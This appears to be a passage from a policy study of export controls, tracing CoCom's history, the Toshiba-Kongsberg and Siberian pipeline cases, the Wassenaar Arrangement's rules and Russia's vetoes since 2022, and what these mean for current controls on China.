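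Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced on 18 July 1989 that the United States would allow sales of AT-class computers to the Soviet bloc, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) reported. The legal ground was foreign availability. Mosbacher stated that 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom sold such computers, according to Physics Today. The sources included Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, and factories in Czechoslovakia and Hungary already assembled some desktop machines. The number of vendors supported the claims about source and quantity. Quality was also easier to compare than for most foreign products because these machines were copies of the IBM design.

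Defense Secretary Richard Cheney publicly objected the next day that the decision would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess." Other CoCom members thought Mosbacher had not gone far enough. After they reviewed the decision, the final order added a more capable IBM desktop and laptops, which Commerce had left out in July at the Pentagon's insistence. The order took effect on 15 August (Lachica, 1989, *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*). It kept the controls on military versions and some graphics workstations, and required exporters to ship complete systems instead of components.

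Cheney and Mosbacher could both have been right. Soviet buyers could already get some AT-class machines, but legal sales by IBM, Compaq and Toshiba might still have given them more, better or cheaper ones. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) found that Soviet demand for domestically made computers dropped steeply as Western machines became available, which suggests that the earlier supply had not met demand. But Soviet customers were also gaining more control over their budgets at the time, and civilian purchases are weak evidence of what the military lacked.

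Politics also contributed to the finding. Physics Today linked it to the Bush administration's wish to expand trade with Eastern Europe, and Commerce sources credited a December 1988 National Research Council report that had urged the government to free most computers from export controls. The evidence of foreign supply was strong, but officials acted on it after the political climate had changed.

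### Why such claims are hard to judge

Exporters know the market, but they profit if the government believes their claims of foreign availability. Richard Perle, who had run export control policy at the Pentagon, complained in 1987 that "commercial greed" threatened six years of work, as Multinational Monitor (1987) reported. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that Commerce had conflicting interests in running the controls. Smaller CoCom governments had a similar problem, since many relied on industry advisers for technical assessments of other countries' proposed exports, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. Their partners suspected that this let companies learn about their competitors' business.

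Officials also have to judge quality largely from documents. Under Part 768, claimants can submit catalogs, manuals, patents and trade articles, along with samples and laboratory comparisons when they can get them. Catalogs give a product's rated performance but much less information about defect rates, spare parts or the difficulty of switching suppliers, which can decide whether a buyer treats two products as substitutes.

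Judging whether foreign supply is sufficient usually requires a forecast. Suppose a target country's military needs 1,000 machines, and a foreign firm made 300 last year and plans to make 1,200 next year. An exporter will cite the plan, and the Defense Department will cite last year's output. The computer subpanel found that "sufficient quantity" and "available-in-fact" had no satisfactory working definitions, so each agency could interpret them as it liked. Intelligence analysts also have to estimate the military's needs, and the 1991 panel criticized analysts for basing estimates of Soviet needs on Western weapons.

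A control can also create the substitute that later undermines it. Revenue from backfill can fund a rival's growth, and even customers who can still buy American products may switch suppliers for fear of losing access. Wallerstein and Snyder describe "de-Americanization," in which foreign buyers replaced American parts, and often whole systems, to avoid US reexport rules. The 1987 panel warned that buyers' preferences are hard to reverse once they change. Wallerstein and Snyder acknowledge that the evidence for this effect in the 1980s was largely anecdotal, and some foreign firms would have entered these markets anyway.

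Under Part 768, a foreign substitute can justify decontrol once it exists, whether or not the control led to its creation. A forecast that a control will create a competitor in five years does not count, even though the government could still prevent that outcome by allowing sales now. To assess such a forecast, officials would have to estimate what would happen both with and without the control, which catalogs and sales receipts cannot show.

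The opposite worry is that officials ignore real availability. An official who frees an item that later turns up in a Soviet weapon can expect blame, while exporters lose sales if a useless control stays in place. The 1987 panel asked Defense to explain the military significance of the low-level products it still controlled, such as some memory chips, and received no answer. On trips to Europe and Asia, its members found that many of these products were available with little or no restriction. Public scandals made officials more cautious. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that the exposure of Toshiba and Kongsberg's illegal sale to the Soviet Union ended any serious effort to loosen controls under Reagan, although that case involved advanced machine tools, not the cheap goods that exporters wanted to free.

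The computer subpanel proposed two changes that would have left less room for argument. The first was a checklist for identifying "commodities," products too common for governments to control. A computer would qualify if it met six of eight conditions, including worldwide production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000 and production in at least two countries outside CoCom. The subpanel gave the AT-class computer as its example. But a product meets these conditions only when it is already widespread, so the checklist would not help with a new technology that has one foreign competitor.

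The second was a "sunset" that would automatically end controls on computer products after a period based on price, perhaps two years for a $4,000 machine and ten years for a $1 million machine. Agencies could appeal, but they would have to justify keeping the control, whereas Part 768 requires the exporter to justify ending it. The subpanel excluded computer manufacturing equipment from the sunset because it stays useful for much longer and withholding it limits a country's ability to build its own production.

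## CoCom, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States coordinated its export controls with the countries best able to sell the Soviet Union what it withheld. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris and drew up common lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. The founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, which agreed on a framework in November 1949 and began work on 1 January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, followed by Portugal in 1952 and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17.

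### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), which advised Congress on technology, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members kept the control lists and their discussions secret, partly because several European governments expected a peacetime embargo to cause political trouble at home. West German officials said the committee would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it.

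According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and until 1976 it had no computer system or simultaneous translation. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists did most of the work.

CoCom's members maintained separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three parts. Members needed CoCom's permission to sell items on the first part. They could sell items on the second part up to a set quantity, and items on the third part freely as long as they monitored and reported how buyers used them. The members reviewed the lists every three or four years.

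CoCom worked by consensus, so any member could block an addition to the lists, a removal from them or an exception for a particular sale. Critics disagreed about which of these vetoes did the most harm. *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Bruce, Geran and Weinrod, 1983), proposed ending the veto over additions but keeping the veto over removals. The National Academies panel of 1987 wanted the opposite. It argued that one objection could leave the other members nominally committed to a control they no longer believed in, which they would then enforce laxly. This argument fits the way CoCom operated, because the committee depended on each government to enforce the rules at home.

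A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception. National representatives considered these requests every week and were supposed to decide within 18 days, though they could extend the deadline. A government could overrule the committee by declaring that a sale was in its national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward cases to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

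CoCom could not investigate or punish anyone. Members copied its lists into national law and enforced them with their own customs officers and police. Their main shared safeguard was a certificate in which the importer's government promised that the goods would not be re-exported without its approval. The National Academies panel found that few members checked on buyers before or after a shipment, and called control of exports to third countries the weakest part of the system.

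### What held it together

The members faced the same military threat. Most belonged to NATO, and Japan had its own alliance with the United States. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the threat more immediate. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, according to one count in the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

The allies also depended on American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Trade did not overtake aid until 1955. Congress tried to use this dependence in the Battle Act of 1951, which required the government to end aid to any country that let embargoed goods go to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if he found that a cutoff would harm American security.

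No president ever cut off aid under the act. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it unclear whether the threat of a cutoff had deterred sales or officials had avoided a confrontation. CoCom's exceptions made a confrontation easier to avoid, because officials could justify continued aid if the committee had approved the sale.

Compromise on the lists did more to keep the allies in CoCom. After the Korean War, European members wanted to expand trade and pressed for shorter lists. According to *Trade as a strategic weapon*, the members cut the three parts of the industrial list from 474 items to 252 in August 1954. In a tacit exchange, American officials got better enforcement from their partners. Washington then shortened its own list to roughly match CoCom's.

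The embargo also cost most members little. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno. Wrubel puts the share in the early 1980s at 2 to 6 percent for the larger European economies and less than 2 percent for the United States.

Sweden and Switzerland made several of the products on CoCom's lists but stayed outside the group, cooperating informally, without any commitment. The United States could put pressure on neutral countries by withholding technology they wanted. Bruce and colleagues report that in late 1982 it held up approval for an American-built semiconductor plant in Austria, and the Austrian government agreed to tighten its controls.

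### Exceptions in the 1970s

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved during the détente of the early 1970s, and requests for exceptions multiplied. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for the mid-1970s.

| Year | Requests | Requests from the United States | Refused | Value approved (millions of dollars) |
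|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 | 214 |

The United States wanted a strict embargo more than any other CoCom member, but it was also the largest applicant for exceptions. American companies led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved exceptions in 1976 and 1977. The United States was also the member most likely to object to other countries' requests, and it objected in 30 of the 31 cases CoCom refused in 1977. Its agencies regularly missed the committee's deadlines, and some foreign officials suspected them of stalling to help American firms. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that Washington used the process for commercial advantage and found none, but the suspicion alone weakened the trust that joint export controls depend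 on.

American requests to approve sales made it easier for other members to make their own. Lind and Mastanduno describe other members following Washington's lead and sometimes ignoring CoCom altogether. In one American case, the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Any government that wanted its own sales approved also had a reason not to examine other members' sales too closely.

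Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, puts approved sales at $590 million between 1971 and 1975, less than 1 percent of the $86 billion that CoCom countries exported to controlled destinations. Most of these sales were of low-performance computers for civilian use. A few approved sales could still matter a great deal, as the Bryant machines did, but the sales that governments never reported were the larger problem.

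A case from 1976 shows how unreported sales hurt companies that followed the rules. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then asked CoCom for an exception because the Soviets could get them from France. Investigators found that French firms had exported such machines without asking the committee, but France never admitted to the sales, so CoCom rejected the request. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

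After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for embargoed goods bound for the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Over the next three years the members added machine tools, semiconductor equipment and some software to the control lists and removed less powerful computers. The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that the revived system was reasonably effective, though imperfect.

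### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The failure began when the American spy John Walker and his family sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, including the fact that the United States could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet officials then looked for machine tools that could cut quieter propellers. Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organization with links to the KGB, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm in Moscow, which approached Toshiba Machine.

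Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. Toshiba had a motive to blame its competitors once it was caught, but the French government did not deny the sales. It argued that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits, that détente had been in fashion at the time, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. From Toshiba's position, refusing the order would no longer keep the technology from the Soviet Union and would only give the business to French firms.

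The sale went ahead in April 1981. It covered four milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Each machine was two stories high, weighed more than 220 tonnes, could move in nine directions at once and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian weapons maker, supplied the computer controls.

CoCom was no longer granting exceptions for such goods, so the companies lied. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, unrestricted model for a civilian electricity project. The Norwegian paperwork described Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software on site between 1982 and 1984, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Unlike other smugglers, they did not route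 the machines through a third country.

Norway could have stopped the Japanese sale on its own, since the milling machines could not do the work without computer controls. But its officials, like Japan's, relied on the exporter's description of the goods. Stopping this sale would still have left the Soviets with the French machines.

The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which used them to make quieter propellers. Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO's sensors could not track the submarines fitted with them. The Soviet Union had needed only one set of machines and some help with the software.

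The sale caused uproar in Congress when it became public in 1987. Toshiba dismissed executives, hired Washington lobbyists and apologized in full-page advertisements in dozens of newspapers, as Bown recounts. Toshiba and the Norwegian government each commissioned an independent investigation. In 1988 Congress passed a law that imposed retroactive sanctions over the sale and set penalties for future violations. Japan and Norway strengthened their export control laws.

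The French sales that had changed Toshiba's mind brought no comparable punishment. Galeev and Sastry count Toshiba-Kongsberg as the only evasion of CoCom that provoked a strong American response. They attribute the response partly to how brazen the evasion was and partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition. Until then, according to Wrubel, the United States had overlooked its allies' violations because it feared that pressure would break up the committee. A company considering a similar sale in 1981 therefore had little reason to expect punishment, and the penalties for Toshiba-Kongsberg came seven years after the contract.

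### The Siberian pipeline

Washington put heavy pressure on its allies in the dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline, although they had broken no CoCom rule. In the early 1980s, Western European governments were working with the Soviet Union on a pipeline to bring Soviet gas west, and European companies had contracts to supply equipment. The Reagan administration opposed the project. On 30 December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, the United States stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

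CoCom allowed members to sell this equipment, so European suppliers could legally keep selling it. In June 1982 the administration extended its ban to equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies and by foreign firms that used American technology under license. European companies now faced American penalties for carrying out contracts that were legal in their own countries.

Allied governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained of layoffs in an already weak economy and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The British also resented that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union wheat. France's foreign minister warned that the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. The allies argued that the ban violated international law, threatened to retaliate and told their companies to fulfill the contracts.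 The ban had barely affected the Soviet Union when the administration lifted it in November 1982.

An extraterritorial rule can deter a company, but it works badly when the company's own government orders it to deliver. The penalties that followed the Toshiba sale worked better because Japan and Norway had agreed to withhold those machines and accepted that the sales were wrong. Both countries tightened their own laws as a result. In the pipeline dispute, the United States was trying to enforce a decision that its allies had never made. Its wheat sales to the Soviet Union also suggested that it would not accept the kind of economic loss it was asking of them.

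CoCom survived the dispute. Ministers met again in April 1983 and February 1985 and kept expanding and updating the controls. The National Academies panel explained that no ally had seriously challenged the principle of withholding military technology. The allies objected to using export controls to punish the Soviet Union's political behavior. The panel recommended that the United States keep the two purposes separate and stop applying its controls to companies inside CoCom countries.

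### The end of the embargo

CoCom's embargo list shrank to 149 items in 1976, 124 in 1985 and 78 after a high-level meeting in June 1990, a year after the United States decided to lift controls on personal computers. These counts measure the decline only roughly, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them. Raanan notes that CoCom tightened its controls during each crisis and then returned them to pre-crisis levels, with wider reforms each time.

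By 1990 communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and CoCom's members made that year's cut for a new reason, to help Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia build market economies by selling them better technology. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August turned their attention to smaller states with dangerous weapons. Raanan predicted that CoCom would disappear from East-West trade and proposed using its methods instead to keep technology from those smaller states.

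The Soviet threat had held CoCom together despite its members' quarrels. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994.

### What the controls achieved

The United States kept its technological lead over the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, but it is much harder to say how much of that lead came from CoCom.

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging a program he had run, and it is unclear from his wording how many of those years were due to the controls. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress.

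A later estimate suggests that much controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. The Defense Department based it on the Farewell documents, files that an officer in the KGB directorate responsible for stealing technology had passed to the West. It calculated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon was campaigning for stricter controls at the time and had an interest in a dramatic number. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Mountain's, which put the lead at two to five years when the Pentagon's figures imply a much longer one. Mountain may have meant only the part of the lead that came from export controls.

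Even if the Pentagon's figures are right, the controls may still have been useful, because the lead might have shrunk faster without them. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain technology abroad. This cost more than ordering the goods from a catalog with a service contract, as an ordinary customer could have done, so the controls at least raised what the Soviet Union paid for them.

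Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet managers had production quotas, which they could miss if they spent time introducing new technology. Factories had few direct links to other industries that could supply parts or expertise. Hanson found that importing Western chemical plants left the Soviets dependent on further imports. Plant managers once made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified turning it three times counterclockwise with both hands. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying Western chips kept the Soviet Union behind, because the technology had moved on by the time its engineers could reproduce a design.

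Soviet archives support this view. Galeev and Sastry describe ministries, factories and intelligence departments competing for the same Western machines and driving up the price. At one point a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all trying to get the same IBM computer.

This is strong evidence that the Soviet Union used technology badly, but it does not show that CoCom made little difference, because the controls also affected what technology the Soviets could obtain. The controls and the planning system probably made each other's effects worse. Smuggled equipment usually came without training, spare parts or visits from the manufacturer's engineers, which badly run factories need most. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" although enforcement was never perfect. That conclusion depends on judgment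 as much as data, because no one can observe a Cold War without the embargo.

### Lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China. Their first is that narrow controls do not stay narrow. The Biden administration promised "a high fence around a small yard," meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. American officials had made similar promises during the Cold War, but three pressures worked against them:

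- Civilian and military industry overlap, so almost any advanced product can look dangerous. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to manufacturing know-how, which has even more civilian uses.
- Presidents used export controls to punish unrelated behavior, such as the Soviet trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky.
- Members of Congress publicized embarrassing sales, which encouraged officials to restrict anything doubtful.

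CoCom's own lists fit this lesson poorly, because they shrank for most of its history. The expansion was mainly in the United States, whose control list had 214 categories by the late 1980s, only 124 of which matched CoCom's, according to Wrubel. This supports a narrower lesson, that the leading country's list tends to grow while its partners press to shorten the common one. Differences between the lists then cause conflict, as they did over the pipeline.

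The second lesson is that some technology gets past controls, and China will make better use of it than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology and wasted much of it. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have already absorbed foreign technology in industries such as solar panels and batteries. If CoCom's effect was due largely to Soviet inefficiency, controls of the same strength should achieve less against China.

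The third lesson is that allies will quarrel, and conditions for cooperation are now worse. The Soviet Union was a nearby military threat to most of CoCom's members and a minor customer. China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany, and it is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, for example by restricting exports of critical minerals. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. After Washington announced its chip controls in 2022, Chinese firms bought equipment from other countries before those countries adopted their own controls.

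In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the United States should keep its controls few and avoid using extraterritorial rules against reluctant partners. Their account of CoCom's best period, which relies on Mastanduno's earlier history of the regime, *Economic Containment*, gives some reason to think this can succeed. From the late 1950s through the 1960s, the United States generally accepted its allies' preference for a short control list and worked with them to enforce it. The system weakened in the 1970s, when the United States sought exceptions for itself, and came under strain in the early 1980s, when it tried to impose its own sanctions on everyone else. American leadership worked best when the United States asked its partners to do only what it was already doing and what they had agreed was necessary. The threat of war was also greater for much of CoCom's best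 period, so American restraint may not fully explain its success.

One reply to this pessimism is that today's chokepoints are much narrower. CoCom tried to control ten broad groups of industrial goods, including machine tools, chemicals, metals and rubber, and neutral countries made some of the same products. Advanced chips depend on tools from a few companies, including one tool that only ASML makes. The policy analyst Emily Kilcrease has told Congress that virtually no chip can be made without some American equipment or design software. With fewer suppliers, a sale like the French one in the Toshiba case is less likely to undo everyone else's restraint.

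Lind and Mastanduno accept that the technology is highly concentrated among American allies, but they point out that this was also true in CoCom's time. They also think a country that controls a chokepoint is tempted to demand more, which gives others a reason to find a way around it. They cite the satellite industry, where foreign manufacturers avoided American parts to escape American rules, and the US share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Other causes may have contributed to that fall, and a satellite component is much easier to replace than an ASML machine. Controls on a narrow chokepoint therefore probably stay effective for longer than CoCom's did for most of the items on its list. They also depend heavily on one or two governments, and the pipeline dispute showed that an ally that disagrees with a control can order its companies to ignore it.

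## The Wassenaar Arrangement and controls agreed outside it

When CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, they had no replacement ready. They kept applying its lists under their own laws while they negotiated a successor, and they let some of the countries CoCom had worked against join the talks. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined in September 1995, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. Negotiators settled the terms that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and the new body began work in 1996 with 33 members. India became the 42nd member in December 2017, and China is still not a member.

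### What members owe one another

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding rules, the *Initial Elements* (1996), name no country or bloc as a target and give the purpose as preventing destabilizing build-ups of arms anywhere. This neutrality made Russian membership possible. It also means that members have no common policy on China, so one of them can license a listed machine for a Chinese buyer without breaking the arrangement's rules.

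Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to allow a sale. In CoCom, one member's objection could block an exception for another member's exporter, but Wassenaar members have no vote on each other's licenses. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, which obliged the Dutch government to control its export but not to refuse the sale. To stop the sale, the US government reportedly had to lobby the Dutch government directly, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article.

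Members share two control lists. The munitions list has 22 main entries, and the dual-use list has nine categories that run from special materials to aerospace. The founding rules require consensus for all decisions, so any member can block a change to the lists. Compared with CoCom, members gave up only the veto over sales. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a guide from the American nonproliferation group Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), instead describes the absence of a veto over list revisions as a difference from CoCom.

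### How an item gets onto the list

A government that wants to add a type of quantum computer to the Wassenaar dual-use list first takes its proposal to the Experts Group, where technical officials from the member states work on the lists. They have to agree on wording that separates machines worth controlling from ordinary ones. They also consider whether countries outside the arrangement can supply the item and whether governments could control it effectively. Under the American foreign availability procedure, officials make a similar assessment of foreign supply, but usually only after a control is in place.

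The Experts Group's recommendation then goes to the Plenary, a meeting of all 42 members normally held once a year in December, where any one member can block it. Every decision requires consensus, so a member can also hold up the wording in the Experts Group, and the proposal may never reach the Plenary. If it fails in December, its supporters normally have to wait a year to try again. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a November 2024 CSIS analysis by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch.

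If the Plenary agrees to a change, each government still has to amend its own law. In the European Union, the Commission amends the common list in Annex I of the dual-use regulation, and the Council and the European Parliament have two months to object. The December 2025 Plenary's changes reached the EU list on 20 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). A single member can no longer block a change at this stage, but it can be slow to apply it at home. Exporters in different member countries can therefore face different rules for most of a year, even when every member has agreed to the change.

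### When one member refuses a sale and another wants it

Wassenaar's reporting rules depend on how sensitive an item is. Members report refusals of ordinary dual-use items twice a year, as totals for each destination. The suggested contents of these reports include the item, the quantity and the reason for refusal, but not the buyer's name, so a licensing officer cannot easily tell whether a rejected customer is the company now applying for a license. For items on the sensitive and very sensitive lists, members report each refusal individually within 60 days, and preferably within 30.

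One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If another member approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the others, also within 60 days. Suppose Germany refuses to export a sensitive machine on 1 March and reports this on 30 April, the last day allowed. Italy approves the same sale on 1 May and reports it on 30 June. Both governments have followed the rules, but the machine may have reached the buyer weeks before Germany learns of the sale.

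The other three supplier regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. All three have a no-undercut rule, according to *Missile Technology Controls*, an archived US Commerce Department guide for exporters.

| Regime | Main subject | Duty when another member has refused the same sale | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Report the approval within 60 days | Applies to refusals in the past three years |
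| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and equipment | Consult the refusing member before approving | Guidelines are not legally binding |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons materials | Consult the refusing member before approving | Covers the same buyer and the same or similar item; excludes refusals under catch-all rules |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and large drones | Consult the refusing member before approving | Not legally binding; excludes refusals under catch-all rules |

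Catch-all rules let a government control an unlisted item because of how the buyer may use it. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) do not apply the no-undercut rule to export refusals made on these grounds, although members share some information about them. The Commerce Department notes that many governments consider such refusals anyway.

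None of the four regimes can force a member to turn down an order. The missile regime (MTCR) has no compliance or verification provisions, and its members settle questions bilaterally. Consultation still lets the refusing government share what it knows about the buyer before the goods leave. Under Wassenaar, the notice comes after the decision, so it can damage the seller's reputation but cannot prevent that sale. In the repeated game described earlier, the notice helps members detect undercutting, but the delay weakens the deterrent.

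Wassenaar's rule is probably weaker because its members disagree about buyers. Few governments defend selling nerve agent ingredients to a weapons program, but many of the goods on Wassenaar's list have large civilian markets. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, Reinsch, then the commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, testified that Wassenaar's leading industrial economies did not regard China as dangerous and had told Washington they would sell there, according to The Star.

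### The blockage since 2022

Russia has remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which set it against most of the other members. A 2026 paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that Russia has been vetoing new control list items in Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Its members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and governments later adopted such controls on their own.

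Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so the public record does not show exactly which drafts Russia rejected or whether other members also had doubts. But SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, attributes the lack of consensus on several additions to a Russian veto. The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) likewise states that the regimes agreed on only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behavior. SIPRI also notes that additions can take a long time to negotiate even without a veto.

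The members have continued to agree on other items. In late 2022, nine months into the war, they adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion, according to NTI. NTI also reports that the December 2024 Plenary updated controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance systems, but that members acted nationally on quantum computing because they had no consensus.

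The Wassenaar Arrangement's Plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 under a Japanese chair. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated or clarified entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. Members removed entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant. The statement mentions no new controls on chips, chipmaking equipment or quantum computers. CSIS describes Russia as using its seat to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests, and clarifying an entry for paragliders does very little to harm them.

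South Korea was due to chair the next Plenary in Vienna in December 2026. No results appear to have been published by 5 December.

### Removing Russia or admitting China

The founding rules have no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would need consensus, so Russia could block it. CSIS also warns that trying to push Russia out could alienate other members and lead several to leave.

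The remaining members could close the arrangement and start again, as CoCom's members did. But all 17 CoCom members had agreed to close it, and they had lost the common enemy it was formed to oppose. Many countries' laws now refer to Wassenaar's lists, and places outside the group, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, have adopted similar controls. European governments also worry that a smaller successor would openly target China. The industry groups that CSIS surveyed disagreed about the remedy. The German engineering association VDMA wanted members to apply proposals despite Russian vetoes, while two Swedish associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

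Sources disagree on whether China ever applied to join Wassenaar. SIPRI writes that China applied to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime in the 2000s, and that the applications stalled over members' concerns about Chinese proliferation. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" to Wassenaar. China's 2004 application to the missile regime is undisputed, as are its talks with Wassenaar, which had reached five rounds by 2008.

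To join the Wassenaar Arrangement, a country must make or export arms or industrial equipment, follow nonproliferation policies, have fully effective export controls and get the agreement of every existing member. One argument for admitting China is that its production could weaken the common control list while it remains outside. Availability outside the group counts against listing an item, so Chinese production of semiconductors and quantum components could lead members to remove those items or decide not to add them. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review China's pending applications, because closer involvement might bring Chinese controls nearer to international standards. China already takes some of its controls, including those on drones, from Wassenaar's list.

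Membership would also give China a veto, and Russia's record since 2022 suggests how a member in conflict with the others might use it. The reporting rules cover only sales and refusals to non-members, so governments would no longer have to report their refusals to sell to China. The United States and Japan may strongly oppose admission, which would be a political victory for Beijing. In 2022, China's foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new CoCom.

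### Parallel lists and the American license exception

Governments that wanted the controls blocked at Wassenaar began to adopt them at home. By CSIS's count, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States and Japan all added controls on quantum computing and semiconductors between February and September 2024. Their officials were working from the same proposals because Wassenaar's members had discussed these technologies together. Norway said the effectiveness of its controls would depend on as many countries as possible adopting the same ones, since buyers could otherwise go around them.

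On 6 September 2024 BIS imposed new American license requirements on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other technologies. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls, it also created an exception that let companies export to countries with such controls without applying for a license. CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced similar controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for each one.

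In the three-supplier model, the exception is a small side payment that gives an ally easier access to American goods if it matches the American list. Washington gives up little by offering it, because it mostly removes a burden that the same rule had just created. The exception rewards a government for adopting a license requirement, however it then decides applications, so an ally could qualify and still approve sales that BIS would refuse. The 11 countries did not include South Korea or Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers for AI chips.

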